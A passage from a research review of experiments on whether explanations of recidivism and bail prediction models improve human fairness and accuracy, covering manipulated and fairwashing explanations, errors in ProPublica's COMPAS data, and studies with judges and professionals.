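After the first round, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men by more than a set limit. They also told some participants which universities were linked to gender. When the bias was indirect, participants who were told about both the bias and the link became more aware of the unfairness and more willing to predict that women would repay. Telling them only about the bias also worked if they saw explanations. This is the best support for the idea behind the parole chart, since it shows that a plain warning can change decisions. However, participants could tell from the warning what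 the researchers were interested in. Extra approvals for women also narrow the gap whether or not those women repay.

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin also found that explanations made decisions less equal. They analysed data from 459 people who bid for Airbnb rentals in New York on behalf of clients. Most of the bidders saw an AI's estimate of the lowest price the host would accept, and some also saw colours showing how each fact, including the host's race, had affected the estimate.

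The researchers subtracted each person's average bid to white hosts from their average bid to Black hosts, so a negative difference means lower bids to Black hosts. Among people who saw the AI's estimates, the median difference was −1.1% of the client's budget without explanations and −2.3% with them (p = 0.025), or about $2 and $5 on a $200 budget. For a pair of nearly identical rentals, the difference grew from zero to about $7 (p = 0.032). The AI's low estimates also tended to lower bids more for Black hosts. Green and Chen had similarly found that risk scores influenced people differently depending on the defendant's race.

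Wang and her co-authors suggest that explanations led participants to see the bias as a real pattern in the market, which it partly was. Among comparable rentals, Black hosts charged an average of $135 and white hosts $162, and participants earned more by guessing prices accurately. So a lower bid to a Black host could be both unequal and well judged. Parole decisions can involve the same conflict when re-arrest rates differ between groups, which is why copying profiles is useful.

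### A design that could settle the question

Daish and colleagues could test the chance explanation with their existing data by drawing eight decisions at random from each person's later conditions, balanced in the same way as the first eight, and recalculating the gaps. If the racial gap still fell from about 27 points to 11, the number of decisions could not be the reason for the drop.

A new experiment should give every condition the same number of decisions and report the direction of any difference in fairness as well as its size. Chiang and colleagues' comparison of groups and individuals is a model for this. They preregistered their plan, had everyone judge six Broward defendants with COMPAS's prediction, and included two defendants identical except for race.

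People working alone were right about 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white ones, but they were only one percentage point more likely to predict reoffending for the Black twin than for the white one. The gap in accuracy may therefore have come largely from which defendants the researchers chose and which of them COMPAS got wrong, rather than from racial bias. However, each of the 93 individuals judged only one pair of twins, so the estimate is too rough to rule out a difference of several points.

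Researchers can easily make many such pairs by copying profiles. The two profiles in a pair should appear far apart, so that participants don't notice the match and adjust their answers. To find biases that run in opposite directions, researchers could split each person's decisions into two halves and calculate the gap in each. A person who really favours one group will tend to do so in both halves, but a gap due to luck in one half doesn't help predict the gap in the other.

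To isolate the chart's effect, a study should compare the decisions people make when they get the same recommendations with and without the chart. The recommendations should come from a model with a known bias, and the chart should describe that bias correctly. Some participants should also work with an unbiased model, to show whether the chart makes people correct a bias that isn't there. The study should also measure accuracy, since people can narrow a gap between groups by making more errors.

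Such a study would need more people. If each participant judged 16 Black and 16 white candidates in both conditions, a study with 48 people could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more in the racial difference in denials. Detecting a change of five points would take about 190 people.

Even then, the result would apply only to laypeople reading profiles. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a way to study officials, in which researchers randomly choose the real cases where a judge sees the AI's recommendation. In an experiment with a pretrial risk tool, seeing the recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. To test explanations the same way, researchers could give the judge a recommendation in every case and add an explanation in a random half.

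## Can explanations make an unfair model look fair?

In a small experiment with law students, most said they would trust a biased bail model when its explanation left out race and gender, but almost none trusted it after seeing how it worked. In an experiment using the Broward records, altered explanations widened the racial gap in participants' own predictions, and participants rated them about the same as genuine ones. However, the researchers did not ask them whether the model seemed fair. The evidence that true but irrelevant details can hide a model's bias comes from other tasks.

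### Altered feature lists

Truthful explanations of a model can expose its bias, as some did in Dodge and colleagues' experiment. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether false explanations could push people towards unfair predictions.

Participants on Prolific each judged 15 defendants from profiles that included race, gender and age. They also saw the study model's prediction and a list of features explaining it. The model was right 62% of the time. The list came from SHAP for 89 participants and from LIME for 71. LIME is another common method, which fits a simple points formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. The other 92 participants saw lists that the researchers had altered.

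To make these lists, the researchers first recorded how 80 other people responded to predictions and explanations. They used the records to estimate which explanations would lead people to answer "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. The model's predictions stayed the same, and the altered lists were meant to support them, so a list could influence people's answers only by changing how they responded to a prediction.

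The racial gap in false positive rates was significantly larger among people who saw the altered lists than among people who saw SHAP or LIME lists (p < 0.05). The researchers do not report a significant change in the gap in false negative rates for this task. Everyone judged the same number of defendants and the researchers kept the sign of each gap, so this comparison avoids the problem that undermined Daish and colleagues' result.

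The paper's text doesn't give the size of the change, but a rough calculation suggests how large it had to be. Fifteen defendants would typically include about four non-reoffenders of each race, so chance alone would give one person's gap a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. With 90 people in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be about 10 points to be significant, or less if the researchers' statistical adjustments removed some of the noise.

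The result for recidivism would be weak evidence on its own, but Li and Yin found similar effects on two other tasks, guessing people's incomes and spotting biased text. They tested both gaps on four tasks, and three of the eight comparisons showed a significant increase. If the tests were independent and the lists had no effect, three or more significant results would occur less than 1% of the time.

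In the experiment, altered lists made people's predictions less equal than genuine lists did. No group saw the score without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind of list compares with the score alone.

Altering the feature lists had an effect, so at least some participants must have used them. Inattention therefore can't fully explain why genuine explanations have had so little effect on accuracy in experiments with the Broward records.

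### Did participants notice?

At the end, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usefulness, transparency and how well they matched the participants' own reasoning. They also rated their trust in the model. On the recidivism task, none of these ratings differed significantly between altered and genuine lists. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong.

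The ratings are indirect evidence for this, because the survey did not ask whether the explanations seemed false. Each person also saw only one kind of list, so they had nothing to compare it with. Genuine lists can look odd too. The researchers measured the correlation between the summed contributions in each list and the model's predictions. On the recidivism task it was 0.97 for SHAP, but only 0.40 for LIME and 0.38 for the altered lists, so someone looking for mismatches between list and prediction would have found about as many with LIME as with the altered lists.

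When the task was to decide whether a text was toxic, participants did trust the model significantly less with altered explanations than with LIME's. Participants given genuine explanations were right more than 80% of the time on this task, so people could probably tell when the highlighted words made no sense. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory that readers need their own knowledge of a task to recognise a bad explanation predicts this result.

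The researchers also used the method to help people answer more accurately. They combined the model's predictions with estimates of what people would answer alone, then altered the lists to steer participants towards the combined answer. On the recidivism cases, the combined answer was right 61% of the time, compared with 58% for the model alone. The 84 people who saw these lists were significantly more accurate than people who saw SHAP or LIME lists, and again rated the lists no differently.

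This is a rare case of an explanation raising accuracy on the Broward records, and it did so while misdescribing the model. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that people understand a model better. A developer who chose explanations only by how well people performed with them might end up with persuasive but false lists.

### Explanations that leave out race

Li and Yin changed people's decisions. An earlier experiment, *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), tested whether a misleading explanation could change people's opinion of a model. It used a different dataset from ProPublica's, with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US state courts. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime.

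The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students were clearest that it should exclude race and gender, and they most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The table also gives each explanation's fidelity, the share of cases in which its rules give the same prediction as the model.

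| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With roughly ten students per row, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more probably isn't. Students' written reasons also showed that they looked mainly for race and gender.

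An explanation can omit race and still match almost every prediction if it uses other facts that are closely related to race. Suppose a model rates every Black defendant as risky and every white defendant as safe. Of 100 Black defendants, 98 live in one district, and so do 2 of 100 white defendants. A rule that rates everyone in that district as risky and everyone else as safe gives the same prediction as the model for 196 of the 200 people, or 98%. A reader who checked the rule against the model's predictions would find it accurate and might never suspect that the model used race.

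Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this danger in *Fairwashing* and studied it on the ProPublica data, without human participants. They imagined a company that fears an audit and searches for a simple explanation of its model that looks fairer than the model is. In the explanation they selected, the share of people predicted to reoffend differed between racial groups by 8 percentage points, compared with 17 in the model itself.

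That account matched only 75% of the model's predictions, but checking the match may not be enough to reveal a misleading account. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a 2021 follow-up, covered several datasets, including COMPAS, and found that misleading accounts matched the models almost as well as honest simple ones. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would have trouble telling them apart.

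### True but irrelevant detail

An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), using records of people who took the US bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

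This model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. An invented example with 1,000 candidates shows how a model could produce these figures. If 948 candidates pass, predicting a pass for everyone is right 948 times. Suppose 29 of the candidates are Black men, of whom 20 pass and 9 fail. A model that predicts a fail for all 29 and a pass for everyone else gets the 20 wrong and the 9 right, so it is right 937 times overall. It wrongly fails more than two thirds of the Black men, yet its overall accuracy is only about one point lower because the group is small.

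Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this, along with charts comparing the candidate with others and the real exam results of three similar candidates. None of the added information revealed that the model used only race and gender.

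| | Basic information | With accuracy statistics | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rated fairness across races, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the group with basic information, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing.

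The results for agreement (p = 0.0025) and trust (p = 0.012) are stronger than the one for racial fairness (p = 0.035). Correll and colleagues asked four questions about fairness, and the racial fairness result would not pass a common correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. But the groups were so small that comparing two of them could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so the detail may have affected those ratings too.

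Reassurance may not explain all of the rise in agreement. The exam results of similar candidates are real evidence about whether someone will pass, so some participants may have used them sensibly and agreed with the model more often as a result. A version that added only decorative or technical detail would separate the two effects. The researchers also gave no group an honest explanation, so the experiment can't show whether irrelevant detail would still reassure people told that the model used race.

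Even a relevant and truthful explanation can wrongly reassure people. Schoeffer and colleagues trained two models for their experiment about professors and teachers, one on gendered words and the other on job-related words. Each explanation highlighted words that its model actually used. People rated the model with job-related words as fairer, although both models made the same mistakes.

### Which of these effects apply to recidivism?

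These experiments involve three different ways of misleading people, and they did not all measure the same thing.

| What misleads the reader | Evidence on recidivism or bail | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A false account of the model | Wider racial gap in people's predictions on the Broward records (Li and Yin) | Similar effects on judgments of income and biased text (Li and Yin) |
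| A selective account that omits race | More stated trust in a bail model (Lakkaraju and Bastani) | None in these experiments |
| True detail that reassures | None in these experiments | More agreement and trust on bar exam results (Correll and colleagues); higher fairness ratings on occupations (Schoeffer and colleagues) |

The categories overlap. The explanation trusted by 88% of law students omitted race and gender, but it also named two facts the model never used, so it was partly false. The one trusted by 70% is a cleaner example of omission. Correll and colleagues' display was also selective, because it showed how similar candidates had actually done but not what the model would have predicted for them.

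None of these experiments tested whether a misleading explanation raises fairness ratings for a model trained on the Broward records. It probably would, given how strongly participants reacted to the use of race, but the effect could be smaller than in the bail experiment. Lakkaraju and Bastani's students had to approve or reject a whole model after reading its rules. Participants in a typical COMPAS experiment instead judge one defendant after another and may barely read the explanations.

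The best protection against a misleading explanation depends on how it misleads. Someone with access to the model can test a false list of features by changing a fact and checking whether the prediction changes as the list implies. A reader has to ask about race directly to discover that an explanation left it out. Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students request explanations of the bail model, including separate explanations for defendants of different races or genders, and only one of the six trusted the model.

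Checking an explanation for errors does not help when every statement in it is true. Correll and colleagues' participants needed information that the display left out, such as the share of Black men whom the model wrongly failed. Even a warning about bias may not be enough if people can't connect it to the facts they see. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, a warning did not significantly lower fairness ratings among people who saw neither explanations nor the link between colleges and gender.

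## How far can results on this dataset be trusted and generalised?

ProPublica's records contain errors, and they record arrests rather than crimes. Most of these faults affect every group in an experiment equally, so they distort figures such as "62% accurate" more than comparisons between explanations. Generalising from online participants to courts is riskier, because judges have information and duties that the participants lack. In the main study with judges, counterfactual explanations were no more useful to them than to laypeople, but the study was small.

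### An error in the two-year table

ProPublica's table of 7,214 defendants makes reoffending look more common than it was. Barenstein (2019) discovered this in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates of the defendants' COMPAS assessments.

The arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica should have left all of these people out, but it kept anyone who had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. The table therefore includes people assessed after 1 April 2014 only if they were arrested again.

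In a hypothetical example, a county assesses 100 people in 2013 and another 100 in October 2014. Of the first 100, 36 are arrested again within two years. Of the second 100, 30 are arrested again before the records end. ProPublica's rule keeps everyone from the first group but only those 30 from the second. The resulting table has 130 people, of whom 66 (51%) are arrested again, although the two-year rate in the first group is 36%.

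The real figures follow the same pattern:

| | Assessed by 1 April 2014 | Assessed later | Whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 2,253 | 998 | 3,251 |
| No new arrest within two years | 3,963 | 0 | 3,963 |
| Re-arrest rate | 36.2% | 100% | 45.1% |

Barenstein's correction removes the 998 people in the middle column. An earlier cutoff, in January 2014, gives almost the same rate (36.3%).

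The correction changes some statistics about COMPAS and leaves others alone. The last row below comes from the same counts.

| | ProPublica's table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 61% | 52% |
| Share of low scores that proved right | 69% | 76% |
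| Accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone | 55% | 64% |

The false positive rate can't change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 people had much the same scores as other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, with false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The figures in Northpointe's defence change more. Among people with higher-risk scores, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 63% and 59% before the correction. Northpointe used ProPublica's table in its reply and also missed the error.

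COMPAS also looks less impressive. Its lead over predicting "no" for everyone falls from about ten percentage points to two.

### What the error does to an experiment

Researchers who draw defendants at random from the table show participants too many reoffenders. In Dressel and Farid's sample, 48% had a new arrest. Participants were right about 68% of these people and 64% of the others, while COMPAS was right about 62% and 69%. Overall accuracy was therefore 65.9% for participants and 65.6% for COMPAS. If 36.2% had reoffended, the same rates would give 65.4% and 66.5%. Both differences are small, but the near-tie between participants and COMPAS depends partly on how many reoffenders the sample contains.

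The error also affects study models. The 998 extra people multiply the number of reoffenders by 3,251/2,253, or 1.44, without adding anyone who did not reoffend. If they resemble the other reoffenders, a defendant whose real risk is *r* will appear in the table to have a higher one:

Risk in the table = 1.44*r* / (1 − *r* + 1.44*r*)

In this table, a real risk of 41% becomes 50%. A model that learns from the table and predicts reoffending above 50% will therefore predict it for anyone whose real risk is above about 41%. Suppose a participant overrules the model and predicts that a defendant with a real risk of 45% will not reoffend. That prediction would usually be right for such people in Broward County, but the experiment would usually mark it wrong because 54% of them have a new arrest in the table.

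Explanations based on these records have the same problem, so they can describe the records accurately and still mislead readers about reoffending in the county. In Dodge and colleagues' example, participants read that 6 of 10 people identical to Iliana had reoffended. If the error inflated that share as much as it did in the table as a whole, the corrected figure would be about 51%.

Some experiments balance their cases so that exactly half of the defendants reoffended. This removes the error from the participants' task, but not from a model trained on the table. Whether or not the cases are balanced, comparisons between explanations are more trustworthy, because every group sees defendants from the same flawed source.

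### Why an answer marked wrong may be right

Participants usually predict whether someone will "reoffend", but the records show only whether police arrested them again. In the invented example below, half of the people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% of those in group B, and never arrest anyone innocent. A perfect participant correctly predicts whether each person will reoffend.

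| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| People with a new arrest | 40 | 25 |
| Correct "yes" answers that the researchers mark wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Participant's measured accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Participant's measured false positive rate | 10 of 60 = 17% | 25 of 75 = 33% |

The participant makes no mistakes in predicting crimes but seems biased against group B. Someone who predicted arrests instead would score better. Experiments that reveal the outcome after each answer may even teach people to do this.

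Limiting the outcome to violent crime may not solve the problem, even though police have less discretion over serious offences. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race. The paper notes that other fields improve the measurement by adding people's own reports of offending, but ProPublica's data has no such reports.

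The same problem affects the facts in a defendant's profile. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests revealed little about a Black man but suggested serious trouble in a white man. A participant who sees "three prior offences" can't tell how closely police were watching the defendant.

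Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if arrest data exaggerate Black defendants' risk of reoffending, making a model fairer may appear to reduce its accuracy while improving its predictions of actual crime. By the same reasoning, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, who lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants, may have been more accurate than the results suggest.

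That is possible, but the dataset can't confirm it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so nobody can calculate how large a correction should be. ProPublica's records cover people whom COMPAS had already scored. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mistakenly describe them as the tool's training data, but Northpointe's development data is secret. Their comparison of the bias in these records with the bias in predictions therefore can't show what bias COMPAS added beyond that in its training data.

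Researchers can instead ask how much error it would take to overturn a result. Suppose the records give the wrong outcome for a random share *e* of defendants. If two groups of participants differ in true accuracy, the experiment will show only part of the difference:

Measured difference = (1 − 2*e*) × true difference

If 10% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, a true gain of 3 percentage points in accuracy appears as 2.4 points, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many participants. Random errors therefore hide the effects of explanations but don't create them. Errors that reflect policing patterns are a bigger problem, because an explanation that draws attention to past arrests could make participants better at predicting new arrests without making them better at predicting crime.

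### Smaller faults in the records

ProPublica checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that 3.75% matched a COMPAS score to the wrong criminal record. A participant who judges 50 defendants would see about two such cases. If answers to those cases are right half the time, the mismatches lower a true accuracy of 65% to 64.4%. This loss is small and should be the same whichever explanation people see.

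Age is a larger concern because predictions depend heavily on it. Barenstein notes that ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, when it collected the data, rather than at the time of the COMPAS assessment. Barenstein puts the error at up to two years, but the dates imply an error of two to just over three years for everyone assessed before April 2014. A defendant whose profile gives an age of 23 may have been 20 when assessed. A model can adjust because it learns from ages with nearly the same error, but participants can't because they rely on their own ideas of what 20-year-olds and 23-year-olds are like.

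The outcome may also be wrong for people who died or left Florida. ProPublica searched records from Broward County and the state prison system, so Barenstein could not tell whether a crime in another state would appear in them. Some defendants recorded as having no new arrest may have been arrested elsewhere.

Recorded race is also unreliable. The categories treat Hispanic as a race and have no entry for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers recorded people's race inconsistently, except for people they designated as Black. If the same is true in Broward County, the "white" group is recorded less reliably than the Black group, which affects every comparison between them. An explanation that the prediction would change "if she had been Caucasian" also presents a recorded label as a fact about the person.

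*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), citing Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, reports that the dataset lacks several of the facts COMPAS uses. This affects experiments that show participants real COMPAS scores. Barenstein mentions defendants with high scores, no prior offences and a non-violent charge. Participants may reasonably reject such a score as absurd, although it may rest on information they can't see. A study model, by contrast, usually has no facts beyond those in the profile. Reluctance to follow a real COMPAS score therefore differs from reluctance to follow a study model, even when the defendants are the same.

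### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

The COMPAS dataset is a common benchmark, a shared dataset on which researchers compare methods. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found that 81 used it. Only Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, was used more often, in 118 articles.

Bao and colleagues, who include criminal justice researchers and computer scientists, argue against using COMPAS in this way. Measuring accuracy or fairness requires correct data on outcomes, which arrest records don't provide. Even a model that meets a formal definition of fairness may not lead to fair treatment, because judges decide whether to follow it and each jurisdiction decides what action a score should lead to. Researchers who copy an earlier experiment also copy its value judgments, often without noticing. For example,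 some papers treat "granted bail" as the good outcome, although many defendants can't afford bail and stay in jail.

Bao and colleagues blame the publishing system for much of the COMPAS dataset's popularity. Reviewers at computer science conferences expect researchers to test new methods on familiar data, and may reject a paper that leaves out a common benchmark. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response to reviews, so they choose a dataset they can download immediately. Each paper that uses the dataset then gives later researchers another reason to use it. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for testing general methods, and collaboration with criminal justice experts for work meant to influence courts.

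The criticism is mainly about papers that present new algorithms, whereas experiments with laypeople measure human behaviour. It still applies directly to experiments that report how accurate people are, because they need data on who really reoffended. An experiment on whether people notice that race decided a prediction doesn't need that data. The criticism also applies to any paper that uses results from Mechanical Turk participants to give advice for judges.

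Fabris and colleagues give a more mixed assessment. They credit the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, and they consider predicting recidivism a realistic task, unlike predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the task in another popular dataset. The most popular alternatives also have serious faults. German Credit, the third most used dataset, describes bank loans from the 1970s, and researchers who used it to study discrimination against women relied on a mistaken code for sex. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards broad claims about the real world based on any of these three datasets. They also warn that anyone can easily identify the defendants in the COMPAS dataset.

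The usual defence of using the COMPAS dataset is that shared data allow comparison. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, accept the criticism by Bao and colleagues but keep the dataset so that others can compare their method with earlier work. Research with laypeople has benefited from shared data. Tan and colleagues could reanalyse the answers Dressel and Farid collected, as could Bansak, and Lin and colleagues could repeat the experiment on the same 1,000 defendants.

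The benefit of sharing a dataset shrinks when studies differ in other ways. Fabris and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way to clean the data beyond ProPublica's steps, which don't fix the data's faults. Experiments with laypeople also differ in questions, payments and models. Any of these may explain a difference between two experiments' results, even if both used data on defendants from Broward County.

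*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on the reliability of machine learning, reports that models trained on the same records can have radically different error rates for the same groups. Combining many models on the COMPAS data reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. By Chouldechova's formula, such a small gap must come with a difference in some other measure if re-arrest rates differ. Most experiments with laypeople use a single model, so the racial gap in its predictions may be partly an accident of how the researchers trained it. Repeating an experiment with several models would show whether people's reactions depend on which model is used.

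### What participants don't know, and what they may know already

Judges have more to go on than a profile. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review published in March 2026, describe the difference with a simple notation. Let *X* be the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. Let *U* be useful facts that the tool can't see, such as signs of remorse, and let *ε* be distractions, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. Then:

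Tool's prediction = *f*(*X*)

Judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

The typical experiment removes *U* and *ε*, so participants have neither the distractions nor extra knowledge to combine with an explanation. In court, a judge might learn from an explanation that a score was high because of a missed hearing, and also know that the defendant was in hospital that day. Experiments with short profiles can't show whether explanations help in such cases.

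The models in these experiments are weak, which leaves little room for accuracy to rise. Their weakness reflects the difficulty of predicting recidivism as much as the limits of the dataset. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, in which the tools ranked a person with the predicted outcome above one without it 64% to 73% of the time. More complex machine learning has not consistently done better, perhaps because the tools use so few facts. Results from Broward County may therefore apply reasonably well to other recidivism tools, but they are a poor guide to explanations of AI systems that are nearly always right.

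Results may also not carry over to other places and times, because all the defendants came from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and police, courts and laws differ elsewhere. Even the label "high risk" has no fixed meaning. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of a new arrest for people with that label ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Participants' reactions to the label may therefore not carry over to a county that uses it differently. The legal question can also differ from the experimental one. US courts may detain people before trial mainly to prevent flight or violent crime, whereas participants in most experiments are asked about any new arrest within two years, which may come long after the trial.

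Participants may also have heard of COMPAS. *Machine Bias* made the tool the best-known example of a racially biased algorithm, and every experiment on ProPublica's data came after it. Many researchers call the tool only "the software" or "the model", but a task about predicting crime from age, race and criminal record may still remind people of the story. At least one of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants assumed the algorithm was racist.

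Suppose 20% of participants know the tool's reputation and rate every prediction 2 out of 7 for fairness, whatever the explanation. The others give an average of 5 with one explanation and 4 with another. The overall averages are then 4.4 and 3.6, so both ratings fall and the difference between the explanations shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8. Random assignment spreads informed participants evenly across the groups, so they are unlikely to reverse a ranking. Their presence matters more for claims about how much people trust recidivism tools in general, or about whether people treat Black defendants differently when they see a score.

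Researchers could measure this easily by asking participants, after the last case, whether they had heard of COMPAS or similar tools. They could also tell one group that the predictions come from COMPAS and another that the same predictions come from an unnamed new tool. If the groups respond differently, the tool's reputation is affecting the results.

### Judges and counterfactual explanations

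In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on eight sitting state judges. The judges had served for 16 years on average, and all of them already used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates scores from nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. In video interviews of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. For each defendant, they saw the facts and the tool's recommendation, made a decision, then saw the counterfactuals and could change their minds.

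These counterfactuals were better than the random ones in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Each changed a single fact, such as adding one more missed hearing, and the judges saw every single-fact change that would have altered the recommendation. They could have used this list to see how sensitive the tool was.

None of them did so for the cases in front of them. At first they took the changes as real, and some were baffled that the same defendant could have both a lighter and a heavier record. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges set them aside and kept their original decisions. Before the second set of four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. The judges in those interviews could explain the idea correctly but still didn't use it.

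Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is partly responsible. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The initial misunderstanding is also dangerous because a judge who detained someone over a conviction that existed only in an explanation would probably violate that person's right to due process.

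One judge, partly an exception, said that a large jump in the recommendation after one small change would raise doubts about the tool: "Why is it this sensitive in making that kind of a change?" The judge could also imagine using a counterfactual to decide what to ask about in court, such as the reasons for an old missed hearing. Experiments with short profiles can't test this use of *U*.

The eight judges all reacted the same way, which is useful but limited evidence about judges in general. If 31% of judges would change decisions because of counterfactuals, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 5% of the time. This sample also wasn't random, since the researchers recruited the judges directly and through one another. The result does match Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, where some laypeople found counterfactuals irrelevant to the real defendant. It doesn't show how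 judges would respond to feature lists.

The interviews also show why judges' own accounts of their behaviour need checking. Most said they relied on the charge and the defendant's record, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. Yet one judge who played down the scores also described accepting them when they were very high or very low, and another accepted the recommendation when it was close to their own view. A third believed judges had to follow the tool so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the study's researchers, who had attended the training, remembered judges being told only that evaluation would be impossible if they never followed the tool.

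### Other professionals

Two studies compare professionals with online participants directly, though neither uses the COMPAS dataset. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the tool of Catalonia's Justice Department. Participants predicted whether people leaving prison would return within two years for a new crime. Some participants came from a crowdsourcing platform. Others were students or practitioners in relevant fields, including professionals who work with RisCanvi.

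Broadly as the researchers expected, the tool helped everyone and professionals did better than non-experts. Experiments with non-experts may therefore underestimate how well experienced staff predict, and perhaps how much they gain from a score. Training, familiarity with the tool and motivation could all have contributed to the professionals' advantage. The study did not test whether adding an explanation to the risk tool helps.

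Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online workers to use an AI system that predicts where crimes will occur. Participants saw no explanation, a text explanation, a visual explanation or a combination of the two. The combination increased the officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions, and no format produced calibrated trust in either group.

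This agrees with the experiments on Broward defendants, in which explanations often changed people's opinions more than their performance. But with only 12 officers, the study might have missed any benefit that wasn't very large. Predicting where crimes will happen also differs from judging a person, and retired officers are no longer accountable for the results. Mehrotra and colleagues report that participants often showed confirmation bias, accepting what fitted their existing views. Professionals base such views on more experience, which may help them catch errors or make them harder to persuade.

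### From predictions to court decisions

A judge who makes the same predictions as laypeople may still decide differently. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* found that judges' decisions in the Pennsylvania cases depended partly on factors unrelated to the chance of a new arrest, while participants' predictions did not. A judge may impose a sentence because the crime deserves it, whatever the offender is likely to do next, so better predictions would not necessarily change the sentence.

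A defendant's race may also affect judges and laypeople differently. Yacoby and colleagues cite studies of real courts in which judges responded to recommendations more harshly when the defendant was Black, which increased racial disparities. Laypeople in Green and Chen's work tended to do the same, but those in Ibrahim and colleagues' work tended to do the opposite. The direction of the effect in one online experiment is therefore not enough to predict what will happen in a courtroom.

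Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools' recommendations, and there is little evidence on when overriding them makes decisions better or worse. The review covers mainly American research and did not use an exhaustive search, so it may have missed relevant studies. Effects can also be larger in particular places even if the average is small, as with the changes in confinement that Bahl and colleagues found in Broward County.

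Judges often override the tool's advice. If they reject good advice because they don't know the reasons for it, explanations could be more valuable in court than in experiments. But an explanation that only made judges comply more often would not be a clear improvement, because some overrides rest on facts the tool never had. Researchers would need to know how often those overrides were right before counting fewer overrides as a success.
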